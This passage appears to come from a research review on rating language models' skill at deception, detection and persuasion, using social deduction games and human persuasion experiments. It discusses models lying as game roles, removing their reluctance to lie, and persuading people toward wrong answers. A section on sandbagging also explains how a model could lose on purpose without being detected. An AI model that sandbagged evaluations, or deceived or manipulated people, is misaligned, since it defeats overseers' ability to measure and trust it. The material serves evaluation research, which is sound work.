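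This could produce the pattern in the Among Us chart even if both skills had improved equally. A model 200 points above average at both would appear about 100 points above average at deceiving and only 40 at detecting, which puts it above the diagonal, while a model 200 points below average at both would appear below it. The newest models would seem to specialise in deception only because they were better at both skills. In Engels and colleagues' Mafia games, by contrast, one model played the whole village, so its detection skill had its full effect.

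The size of this distortion depends on the averaging assumption, which may be wrong. A single persuasive crewmate might convince the other four, and then good detection would count for much more. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also ran 400 games in which one model played both impostors and one model played all the crewmates. Llama 3.3 70B did better as the impostors and the smaller Phi-4 did better as the crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso take this as support for their conclusion. Team mixing can't explain the result, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

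The games' rules may also affect the ratings. Crewmates in Among Us can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, so the detection rating partly reflects how efficiently they work. Villagers in Mafia can't win this way. Among Us also has two deceivers who can support each other's stories, while the Mafia player is alone. Engels and colleagues warn that adding more Mafia players or mixing models of different ability could change their result.

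The studies also tested different kinds of models, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B appear in both. Engels and colleagues included several small, older models, and none of their 14 was a dedicated reasoning model like OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek R1, which both played Among Us. Detection may improve quickly while weak models are learning to follow a discussion, then level off, a pattern that Engels and colleagues' general model of such skills allows. If so, both findings could be correct for the range of ability each study tested.

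"Better" means different things in the two studies. Engels and colleagues use it to mean a higher Chatbot Arena rating, which they acknowledge is an imperfect measure of general ability. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso compared models by release date and type of training. A small new model can be weaker than a large old one, so a trend over time may not match a trend with ability.

### Detection without a crowd

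*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) introduces Mini-Mafia, a smaller game that separates the skills more cleanly. It has one Mafia player, one detective and two villagers. At the start of every game, one villager dies and the detective learns who the Mafia player is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. Since the detective knows the truth and the Mafia player wants to hide it, the result usually depends on which of them the remaining villager believes.

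Costa and Vicente estimate three numbers for each model: m for deception as the Mafia player, d for disclosure as the detective, and v for detection as the villager. If p is the probability that the Mafia player wins, their formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

If the detective is stronger by one unit, raising v from 1 to 2 lowers the Mafia player's chance of winning from 27% to 12%. If the Mafia player is stronger by one unit, the same change raises that chance from 73% to 88%. So v measures how strongly the villager responds to the better performance, and a higher v helps the villager only when the detective performs better.

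The researchers ran 100 games for each of 140 combinations of 10 models. To test the formula, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the combinations and used it to predict win rates for the rest. The formula's squared error was 77% lower than that of always predicting a 50% win rate. A small set of ratings can therefore predict results in this game well, at least for combinations similar to those tested.

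Larger models had no consistent advantage. Grok 3 Mini, a small model, was the best detector and voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more advanced model, voted correctly 50.6% of the time, about the same as choosing between the two suspects at random. In one published game, it voted to arrest the detective after writing that it was leaning towards believing her.

These results support Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's finding that more advanced models aren't necessarily better detectors. They don't show that deception is improving faster than detection, because larger models weren't uniformly better at deceiving either. They also suggest that "detection" in an ordinary game combines several abilities. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, was the worst at disclosure. In 69.9% of its games as the detective, it never revealed its role. In a larger game, this mistake would lower a team's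 detection results even if its other members were good at spotting lies.

All these studies have many more games than models, which limits what they can show about trends across models. Extra games make each model's score more precise, but they don't add models to compare. Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* is an extreme case, with 90,720 games and nine models. In its Impostor Game, three of four players receive the same secret word and the fourth receives a related one. The players describe their words, then vote on who is the odd one out. Models that were more accurate at detection tended to do better overall (correlation 0.61), but the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

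### Werewolf leaderboards

Several public rankings use the game Werewolf. An early one, *Werewolf Arena* (2024), has two werewolves hiding among eight players. Its designers chose rules under which a model playing both sides would win about equally often on each. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) notes that its ratings compare models only with one another, not with people.

Foaster, a French startup, extended that design and published separate ratings for each role. Two wolves face four villagers. The villagers include a Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and a Witch, who can save one victim and kill one player. The players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes. One model plays both wolves and another plays the whole village, so the results avoid the mixed-team problem in Among Us.

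Seven models from 2025 played 210 games in Foaster's first round-robin, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Foaster says each pair played ten games, which matches that total and means that each model played 60 games, presumably 30 in each role. The Decoder instead reported ten games per pair in each role, which would make 420. GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, or 58 out of 60.

The table shows each model's ratings and how far each rating is from the average for its role. Foaster's overall rating is the average of the two role ratings, so the detection ratings for Qwen3 and GPT-OSS can be calculated from their overall and deception ratings.

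| Model | Deception rating | Detection rating | Deception, compared with average | Detection, compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 | +357 | +227 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 | +12 | +111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 | −48 | +24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1077 | 1275 | −74 | +26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 | −44 | −10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1168 | 1091 | +17 | −158 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 931 | 1029 | −220 | −220 |

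The average detection rating is 98 points higher than the average deception rating, so a typical village would beat a typical pair of wolves in about 64% of games. This gap may come from the game's rules as well as the models' skills. Comparing each model with the average for its role removes the gap.

The results on that comparison don't settle the dispute. GPT-5 stands out more as a deceiver than as a detector, which fits the Among Us finding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, second overall, is average at deceiving and well above average at detecting. With 30 games per role, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points, or 130 rating points, either way, and most of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

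GPT-5 has a clear lead. It won 58 of its 60 games, about six more than the published ratings imply, so the ratings probably understate its advantage over this group. With only two losses, there is little evidence about how large that advantage is.

Foaster also measured how successfully the wolves manipulated the village. GPT-5's success rate was 93% on both the first and second days of the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 60% to 44% and Kimi-K2's from 53% to 30%. The company attributes the declines to the villagers having more information as the game goes on. Among the models it added later, Grok-4-fast had a deception rating of 1242, second only to GPT-5, while the standard Grok-4 had a higher detection rating (1312) than the fast version (1219).

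### The 2026 rankings

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data science competition platform, added Werewolf to their Game Arena in February 2026. Kelly (2026) reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in a ranking dated January 22. The leaderboard's "Equilibrium Rating" covers play on both sides, so a high position alone doesn't identify a strong deceiver. The Game Arena analysis discussed earlier separates the roles, so it is more useful for measuring deception.

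A newer ranking uses Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. On Clocktower Radio, two models meet in mirrored games with eight characters, so each plays both the Good side and the Evil side, which does the deceiving. The site fits one Bradley-Terry rating to all the results, with 1500 as the average. These were some of the leading models as of May 1, 2026:

| Model | Rating | Wins as Good | Wins as Evil | Matches |
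|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1700 ± 78 | 82% | 55% | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 (Medium) | 1698 ± 61 | 76% | 63% | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1678 ± 91 | 73% | 54% | 37 |

The top two models have almost the same overall rating, but Kimi K2.6 won 74% of its games as Evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 58% and made up the difference by winning more often as Good. The Evil win rate is more relevant to deception than the overall rating, but it is also less certain because it comes from only one side of a few dozen matches. Even the overall ratings are uncertain enough that the margins of error for Kimi K2.6, in first place, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in ninth, overlap.

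## Does a higher deception rating mean better deception?

An impostor in Among Us can win without telling a lie. If it kills quickly, avoids witnesses and keeps quiet in meetings, the game may end before anyone has reason to question it. Its deception rating rises by as much as if it had talked the crew into ejecting an innocent player, because the formula uses only the result. An impostor can also win because its opponents break the rules. And a model that could deceive well may lose because it refuses to lie.

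### Measuring suspicion as well as wins

To find out how far a rating reflects deception, researchers need a separate measure of deception. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, built a version of Among Us called AmongUs-X for this purpose. Before anyone speaks in a meeting, every living player states how likely it thinks each other player is to be an impostor. The players answer again after the discussion, just before they vote.

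An impostor's deception score is the average fall in the living crewmates' suspicion of it during a discussion. Suppose three crewmates put the chance that a player is an impostor at 50%, 40% and 30% before the discussion, and all three put it at 30% afterwards. The falls are 20, 10 and 0 points, so the score is +0.10. A negative score means the crewmates became more suspicious.

Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models. In 1,920 games, a single model played every role. In the other 6,798, one model played the crew and a different one played the impostors. In the single-model games, all 21 models had negative average deception scores, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005. Yet the impostors won about 26% of those games. Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

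The scores don't quite show that a higher rating means better deception. Discussion pools what the crewmates saw, so suspicion of a guilty player will tend to rise whatever the player says. If the evidence alone would have raised suspicion by 20 points and an impostor's lies held the rise to 5, the impostor deceived the crew well but gets a negative score because suspicion still rose. An impostor that nobody suspected beforehand can't gain much either, because suspicion can't fall below zero. AmongUs-X also gave listeners help that ordinary players lack, since the simulator checked players' claims about where they had been against its own records and could add a "lie detected" notice to a listener's prompt.

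For the games between different models, Mirakhor calculated Bradley-Terry, TrueSkill and "win-rate Elo" ratings for each role. Win-rate Elo is the logarithm of a model's odds of winning in that role, with no adjustment for its opponents. The table shows how each rating correlates with separately measured skills across the 20 models in these games. "Survival" combines how long an impostor lasted with the share of the crew it killed.

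| Rating method | Crewmate rating and detection | Impostor rating and deception | Impostor rating and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-rate Elo | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Under all three methods, the impostor ratings are only weakly related to deception. Mirakhor infers that this is a fundamental limitation of any rating based only on wins and losses.

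### Are win-loss ratings blind to deception?

A win-loss rating doesn't record how a competitor won, but the crewmate ratings come from the same games and correlate with detection, so results can reflect a skill when that skill decides games. Whether they reflect deception depends on how much deception matters in the game. It should matter much more in Mini-Mafia, where the last villager has to choose between two conflicting stories, than in Among Us.

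The weak correlation is also very uncertain. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% interval of about −0.25 to 0.60, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. Mirakhor gives a narrower interval, −0.10 to 0.42, but got it by resampling meetings. That interval reflects how precisely the games measured these 20 models, but not how much the correlation might change with 20 others. The correlation of 0.47 with survival is similarly uncertain (about 0.03 to 0.76), so the data don't establish that survival matters more than deception. Some link with survival is also built in, since impostors win mainly by killing crewmates and the survival score counts kills.

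The agreement between the three rating methods adds little evidence, because they all use the same 6,798 results. Twenty models can form 380 pairings of a crew with an impostor model, but Mirakhor ran only 74 of them. Win-rate Elo doesn't adjust for which crews a model faced, so a model that happened to face weak crews will look like a strong impostor.

When models played against copies of themselves, those that won more often as impostor also tended to have better deception scores (correlation 0.65 across the 21 models), although Mirakhor's text calls the relationship essentially flat. This seems to contradict the main finding, but weak detection probably explains much of the correlation. A model that is bad at spotting impostors is easily deceived by copies of itself, which raises both its impostor wins and its deception score. Holding detection skill constant reduces the correlation to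 about 0.16.

AmongUs-X may also have narrowed the differences in deception that it was meant to measure. After each kill, the simulator supplied the impostor with an alibi. For each meeting, it offered three lies: claim to have been in a plausible room, frame a particular crewmate, or say that the victim was alive somewhere else. A filter rejected speeches in which the impostor gave itself away and made it try again. Mirakhor added these aids because impostors otherwise confessed to kills or said nothing useful when challenged. With the filter, 54.6% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. But the aids also supply lies to models that can't invent decent ones themselves, and smaller differences between models usually mean weaker correlations.

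The same aids may explain why larger open-weight models in AmongUs-X were better at detection but no better at deception. If larger models are better at inventing lies, a ready-made menu would hide that advantage. The result fits the Mafia experiments of Engels and colleagues, in which detection improved faster than deception, but conflicts with the original Among Us study.

### Deception without words

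Mirakhor's deception score covers only what changes during a meeting, but an impostor can mislead a crewmate before then, for example by pretending to repair wiring while the crewmate watches. If the trick works, suspicion is already low when the meeting starts, so the benefit shows up in the impostor's survival rather than in its deception score.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, studied this kind of deception in a version of Among Us built in Minecraft, where models see images and move through a three-dimensional world. They identified 23 kinds of deceptive act in 48 game logs, then had a language model label these acts in other games. Over 192 games, the acts most closely associated with an impostor win were killing when no one could see (correlation 0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Making up an alibi had almost no association with winning (−0.02).

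This is not enough evidence to conclude that silent deception works better than talk. Impostors usually have to kill to win, so the games they win will contain more kills and escapes however deceptive they are. Talk also had little chance to affect the outcome. Of the 105 games the crewmates won, they won 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out the impostors.

Ahn and colleagues also ran a tournament between 12 models. The three best impostors faked tasks 12.6 times per game on average, compared with 1.9 times for the three worst. Six models chosen from the extremes are weak evidence of a general pattern, and in the earlier 192 games, faking tasks had no clear association with winning (−0.07). The researchers caution that some of the acts they label deceptive may simply be good play. But if faking a task counts as deception, some of what Mirakhor attributes to survival is also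 deception.

Counting lies isn't a good alternative. In the text-based games of *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), outright falsehoods tended to be associated with losing, and the paper interprets deception as a defensive strategy. A player under suspicion has more reason to lie, so frequent lying may be a sign that the player is already at risk of losing.

### Winning because opponents fail

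*MINDGAMES* describes a competition that was part of the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference and drew 944 agents from 76 teams. It produced 29,571 games of four kinds. One of them, Secret Mafia, sets two Mafia members against a doctor, a detective and two villagers. Agents had to submit legal moves in a fixed format, and many failed. Some, for example, tried to protect a player who was already dead. The software corrected some errors or allowed a retry, but other errors ended the game.

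The top Secret Mafia agent in the division for small open-weight models made errors in 4 of its 130 final-stage games. Its opponents made errors in 129 of them, and those errors ended 61 games. Secret Mafia games that broke off lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so most ended before anyone had much chance to deceive. The organisers conclude that a high place in this ranking mostly reflects surviving other agents' failures.

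Suppose an agent never makes an error and wins half the games played to the end. If its opponents forfeit half of all games and each forfeit counts as a win for the agent, it wins 75% overall. Against opponents who all have the same rating, that win rate implies a 191-point lead, even though the agent has no advantage in deception.

The organisers suggest that other competitions check what share of games contain an error and how far the typical failed game got before it broke off, compared with the normal length. If errors affect more than about 30% of games and the median failure comes before the halfway point, they advise treating the leaderboard as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures.

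The organisers counted errors in 50.3% of final-stage Secret Mafia games. That figure probably covers only the games that an error ended, because each of the three leading small-model agents had only one error-free game. The rate was 8.5% in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields. The thresholds are rules of thumb drawn from four games in one competition, but the two numbers are easy to publish beside any rating.

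Evaluators could also fit the ratings only to games that ran to the end. This would remove wins caused by an opponent's error, but it would also leave a different set of games, with the more reliable agents overrepresented. Preventing errors is better, and the organisers have released a fixed set of opponents with low error rates for later agents to play.

### Models that can lie but won't

Several teams in the competition reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as Mafia, even though the role requires it. The organisers link this to training that rewards truthfulness. This reluctance lowers a deception rating just as a lack of skill does.

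Suppose a model playing the deceiver lies freely in two-thirds of its games and wins 60% of those. In the other third, it hesitates or confesses and wins only 10%. Its overall win rate is 43%, which against average opponents would put its rating 47 points below theirs. If it always lied freely, its rating would be 70 points above theirs. Someone who removed the reluctance would have a much more capable deceiver than you would expect from its original rating.

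Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, measured willingness and skill separately by letting models choose their own role. Five players go on a mission, and each secretly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotaging the mission unless the cooperators correctly accuse one of them. The rules stay the same in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company.

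Among the 12 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet defected least often, in about 5% of its choices, but was the most successful when it did. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected about 80% of the time and was less successful. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two models defected in different circumstances. Going by the published rates, more than nine tenths of Claude's defections came in two of the ten settings, the fantasy quest and a criminal gang in which the usual moral roles are reversed, while Gemini defected often in all ten.

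Claude also came first in the overall TrueSkill ranking, with 33.7, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came second to last, with 21.8. But that ranking combines both roles, and Claude was nearly always cooperating.

Willingness varies widely among newer models too. In the *Four Bridges* (2026) game, models deceived 73% of the time on average without being told to, and rates for individual models ranged from 6% to 100%. Willingness also depends on instructions. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a survival game in which agents announced what they would do next. When the rules didn't permit lying, 44% of announcements proved false, and explicit permission raised this to 65%. Some of those agents may have changed their minds after making the announcement.

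How readily a model deceives when instructed to doesn't reliably predict how readily it deceives without instruction. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived readily when told to but much less when it only had an incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was highly deceptive in both conditions. The instructed condition also included worked examples, so the instruction alone may not explain the difference.

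The same paper reports that training can change willingness and skill separately. Training a model on honest answers made it lie less often. Training it on successful deception made its lies more effective without clearly changing how often it told them. A deception rating might fall in the first case and rise in the second, but it wouldn't show whether willingness or skill had changed.

### Finding the ability behind the reluctance

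Evaluators can try to overcome a model's reluctance and then rate it again against the same opponents. The easiest way is to improve the prompt, perhaps by explaining that all the players have agreed to a game in which lying is allowed. A stronger method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. If a few examples raise the rating sharply, the model probably had the ability already, whereas a slow rise over thousands of examples more likely means the training taught it something new.

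The competition teams' experiments show how hard it can be to tell these apart. One team started with a small model, Qwen3-8B, that won 21.7% of its Secret Mafia games. Better prompts raised this to 25%, and adding a system for remembering and analysing the discussion lowered it to 16.7%. The team then fine-tuned the model on more than 10,000 examples from a larger model's games, and its win rate rose to 45%. Because the examples came from a stronger model, much of that gain may have been new skill.

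Another team used GPT-5-mini without fine-tuning, with one copy assessing the situation and another choosing what to do. This setup won 62.5% of its games as Mafia, up from 25% with minimal prompts. Against the same opponents, that is a gain of 280 rating points without changing the model. However, the percentages match 5 wins in 8 games and 2 in 8, so the true gain could be far smaller. Like a test score, a rating therefore measures a model together with its prompts and software.

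Olson and colleagues tried a seemingly more direct test by altering the weights of several open models to remove their tendency to refuse. Gemma and DeepSeek then defected much more often, while Qwen and Llama changed less. But the altered models were generally worse at achieving their goals. Perhaps the tendency to refuse had not been hiding much skill, or perhaps the alteration damaged other abilities the game requires.

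### Losing on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a harder problem than reluctance because the model may try to conceal it. Whether a rating would reveal it depends on how the model loses.

Suppose a model is 200 points stronger than one opponent and 600 points stronger than another. Playing its best, it would win 76% of games against the first and 97% against the second. If it deliberately throws 30% of its games at random, those figures drop to 53% and 68%. A model that won 53% against the first opponent while playing its best should win about 92% against the second, so winning only 68% would look suspicious. Evaluators could check for this by including some very weak opponents and comparing actual results with those expected from the ratings.

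This check would not identify the cause, because a model that refuses to play or submits invalid moves in 30% of games would produce the same pattern. A more careful sandbagger could avoid detection by playing every game as if it were 180 points weaker. Its results would then fit the rating formula well, but its rating would be too low.

Fine-tuning a model to win might overcome some sandbagging, as it might overcome reluctance. A sudden improvement would suggest that the model had been playing below its ability. Without one, evaluators couldn't tell whether the model was still sandbagging or had already been playing as well as it could. Evaluators can also check whether a model plays much worse as a deceiver than they would expect from its other abilities. Such a gap would only be a reason to investigate further, because an honest model that is reluctant to lie would show the same gap.

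### Measuring changes in belief

Some of these difficulties come from relying on the final result, which depends on kills, tasks and forfeits as well as talk. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, instead measured how single messages change a listener's beliefs. They had language models play 200 seven-player games of Werewolf and collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them. They then showed these moments to 40 open-weight models and settings, with up to 120 billion parameters, each in the role of a villager.

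Before each message, the listening model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly on the village's side) to +3 (strongly on the wolves' side). Afterwards, it reported how far each belief had shifted, on a scale of the same length. A direct accusation moved beliefs about the accused towards "wolf" by 0.98 on average when it came from a villager and by 0.74 when it came from the wolves' side. When the listener already trusted the accuser, the accuser's true side made almost no difference, with shifts of 0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for wolves across accusations of both strengths.

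Larger models were harder to persuade, but only when they already distrusted the source. When distrusted wolves made accusations, the smallest models still moved 0.30 towards believing the claim, while models with at least 30 billion parameters moved 0.12 away from believing it. Yang and colleagues showed each model its own earlier rating when asking how far its belief had shifted, and they note that this may have anchored its answer.

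These results show how easily models believe an accusation, but they don't rank the models that make accusations. Yang and colleagues suggest studying speakers next, and their method could be adapted to do so. Evaluators would keep the listeners and the game history fixed, have each model write the wolf's next message, and measure how far the message moved the listeners from the truth. Comparing that shift with the effect of a neutral message would correct the main weakness in Mirakhor's score, which has no such baseline. Evaluators could also treat each pair of messages as a contest, won by the one that misled the listeners more, and fit a Bradley-Terry rating to the results.

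A rating of this kind would exclude wins by forfeit and lucky kills, but it would also miss deception by action, and a model unwilling to lie would still score low. Its accuracy would depend on whether listeners report what they believe. Mirakhor tested this by comparing stated probabilities with the truth and found average errors below two percentage points. But only 2% to 6% of the players judged in that test's data were impostors. In games with one or two impostors among five to seven players, the figure should be 20% to 40% at the start, so the test may not have used the judgements that matter for deception. Checking whether players vote in line with the suspicions they report would be a more direct test.

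## How is persuasion rated, and who judges it?

Researchers who want to rate persuasion first have to decide what counts as a win, because arguments don't have rules that determine the winner, as a game of Mafia does. Some researchers show a judge two texts and ask which is more persuasive. Others stage a debate and ask who won. Others record a listener's opinion before and after a conversation, or observe what the listener does afterward.

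Comparing two texts or judging a debate produces a winner and a loser, which is enough to compute Elo or Bradley-Terry ratings. A change in belief is a quantity, such as 8 points on a 100-point scale, and it involves a persuader and a listener instead of two rival persuaders. It is also the outcome most relevant to danger, because a fraudster succeeds only if the victim is convinced enough to send money, however well written the letter is.

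### Which text is more persuasive?

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes PersuasionArena, an early persuasion contest with Elo ratings. The researchers collected pairs of similar tweets that the same company account had posted within 45 days of each other, one with many more likes than the other. A model received the less popular tweet and tried to write a better one. The original tweets also competed, with the more popular one as the human standard. The judge was a small language model that the researchers had trained on the tweets and their likes.

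In their ICLR 2025 abstract, Singh and colleagues report that GPT-4o loses only 36% of the time to the best human persuader. But in the 2024 version, the human standard's rating averaged 1357 and GPT-4o's averaged 1251, so GPT-4o should have won about 35% of the time and lost 65%. GPT-4o also scored below the human tweets on all twelve tasks. Singh and colleagues may have swapped wins and losses in the abstract, or the conference version may use different results. Either way, the figure is mainly of historical interest, because the "best human persuader" was the more popular of two company tweets and GPT-4o is now an old model.

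The highest-rated model, at 1304, was a small model the researchers had trained on the same kind of data as the judge. It may have learned what this judge prefers as well as what readers prefer. The judge picked the more popular of two real tweets about 81% of the time, even though its training data included the test tweets. Likes are also a doubtful measure of persuasion, since people can like a tweet for its humor without being persuaded to buy anything.

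Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. For the *Persuasive-Pairs* dataset, people judged which text in each of 2,697 pairs of short texts used more persuasive language (*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, 2024). Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they judged only how persuasive the language sounded, so the ratings don't show whether the texts persuaded anyone.

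### Who wins the debate?

A debate tests more than style because each side has to answer the other. One side of a motion may be easier to defend, so Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark has each pair of models debate twice, swapping sides. Three models judge the debates, and the benchmark computes Bradley-Terry ratings from their decisions.

In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 8 rating points. This win rate is consistent with 256 of 500 individual verdicts. Even if all 500 were independent, the margin of error would be more than four percentage points either way, so the model and the debaters were about evenly matched. By average score,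 the model ranked 6th of 21.

The raters generally scored the model higher than the people on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality. Their own opinions also tended to move towards the side they named as the winner. This suggests a link between winning debates and changing minds, although raters could have named a side the winner because they had come to agree with it.

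*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gave the same debaters two Bradley-Terry ratings. Thirteen students and nine setups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium held 192 debates on British politics. For the first rating, 3,234 people read pairs of excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. For the second, a debater won when the opponent conceded or withdrew its opening claim.

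Readers ranked all nine model setups above every student. In the ranking by concessions, a student came first and four more were in the top ten. The setup that readers ranked first, a version of GPT-4o with several cooperating agents and a database of arguments, came 13th by concessions, while the student they ranked last came 10th.

The two rankings order 38% of pairs of debaters differently, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. With only 22 debaters, a gap this size could easily arise by chance. Robinson and colleagues interpret the concession ranking as a measure of logical strength, but it also depends on stubbornness, because a model lost only if it conceded. The readers' ranking is limited because it is based on four-turn excerpts rather than whole debates.

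### How far does the listener move?

Researchers who measure belief change usually assign people at random to a persuader or to a control condition and compare the groups' opinions afterwards. Chen, Kalla and Le did this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), with seven models and 19,145 participants in two experiments. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage and about lower college fees for illegal immigrants.

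On immigration, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average (95% interval 18.5 to 22.1), while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points (11.0 to 16.0). On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points (12.2 to 15.0), compared with 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) for a video. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used an adjusted result from an earlier study instead. Comparing a chat with a video also mixes the effect of the persuader with the effect of the format. A typical chat had seven turns and over 600 words from the model, while the video lasted a minute at most.

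The experiments also ranked the models. In the later one, on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 16.7 points, GPT-5 by 14.5, Gemini 3 by 13.6 and Grok 4 by 10.7, each with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Claude was clearly ahead of Grok, but the differences between neighbours in the ranking were too small to be conclusive. The order also depended on the prompt. Across both issues, GPT-5 had the larger estimated effect when the prompt only asked the models to persuade (20.4 points to Claude's 17.4), while Claude was well ahead when the prompt told them to rely on information (20.3 points to GPT-5's 11.0).

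In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against stronger human competition. In their first three studies, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

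| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Laypeople selected by a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI's lead seems to come largely from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). A contest with a word limit could therefore rank people and models very differently from one without.

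In the fourth study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more per person than professional canvassers did (11.3 to 18.1). Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

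Persuasion towards false answers is closer to the danger that evaluators worry about. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct quiz answers and paid human persuaders for steering them to an assigned answer, right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when the persuader was a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (4.7 to 10.6). When the assigned answer was wrong, the difference was 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8).

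Earlier comparisons were less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely between studies and that differences in context explained much of the variation. Any claim that AI is more persuasive than people should therefore specify the model, the human group, the format and the date.

### Turning belief change into wins

The quiz experiment is the easiest to convert to ratings. Each attempt is a game between persuader and listener, and the persuader wins if the listener picks the assigned answer. When that answer was wrong, Claude won 45.7% of games and the human persuaders won 35.4%, which puts Claude 75 rating points ahead if both faced similar listeners. Some quiz takers would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion, so evaluators also need a control group to measure how much of each win rate is due to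 the persuader.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same structure for two models. A persuader tries to make a listener accept a false fact, and the listener's resistance is one minus the persuader's success rate. With many pairings, evaluators could fit separate persuasion and resistance ratings, as they do for deception and detection. Otherwise, a persuader that happened to face gullible listeners would look too strong. This matters because, according to *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), models differ far more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade.

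When opinions are measured on a scale, evaluators need another step to determine a winner. They can pair two listeners who start with similar views, give each a different persuader, and award the win to the persuader who moves their listener further. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises a result that already has nearly this form, from Salvi and colleagues' experiment with 900 participants. GPT-4 had a 64.4% success rate against human persuaders when it had personal information about its listener. The summary also gives an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, which is the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 64.4%. This is equivalent to a lead of 103 rating points.

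Such a rating depends on the listeners as well as the persuaders. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, the AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters would translate to winning about 56% of paired comparisons, a lead of 45 rating points. If the standard deviation were 10, the AI would win 63% and lead by 91. The average effect is the same, but the rating gap is smaller when listeners' responses vary more. Evaluators would need about 230 comparisons to distinguish a 56% win rate from an even contest. The conversion also discards the size of each win, because moving a listener 1 point further than a rival counts the same as moving them 40 points further.

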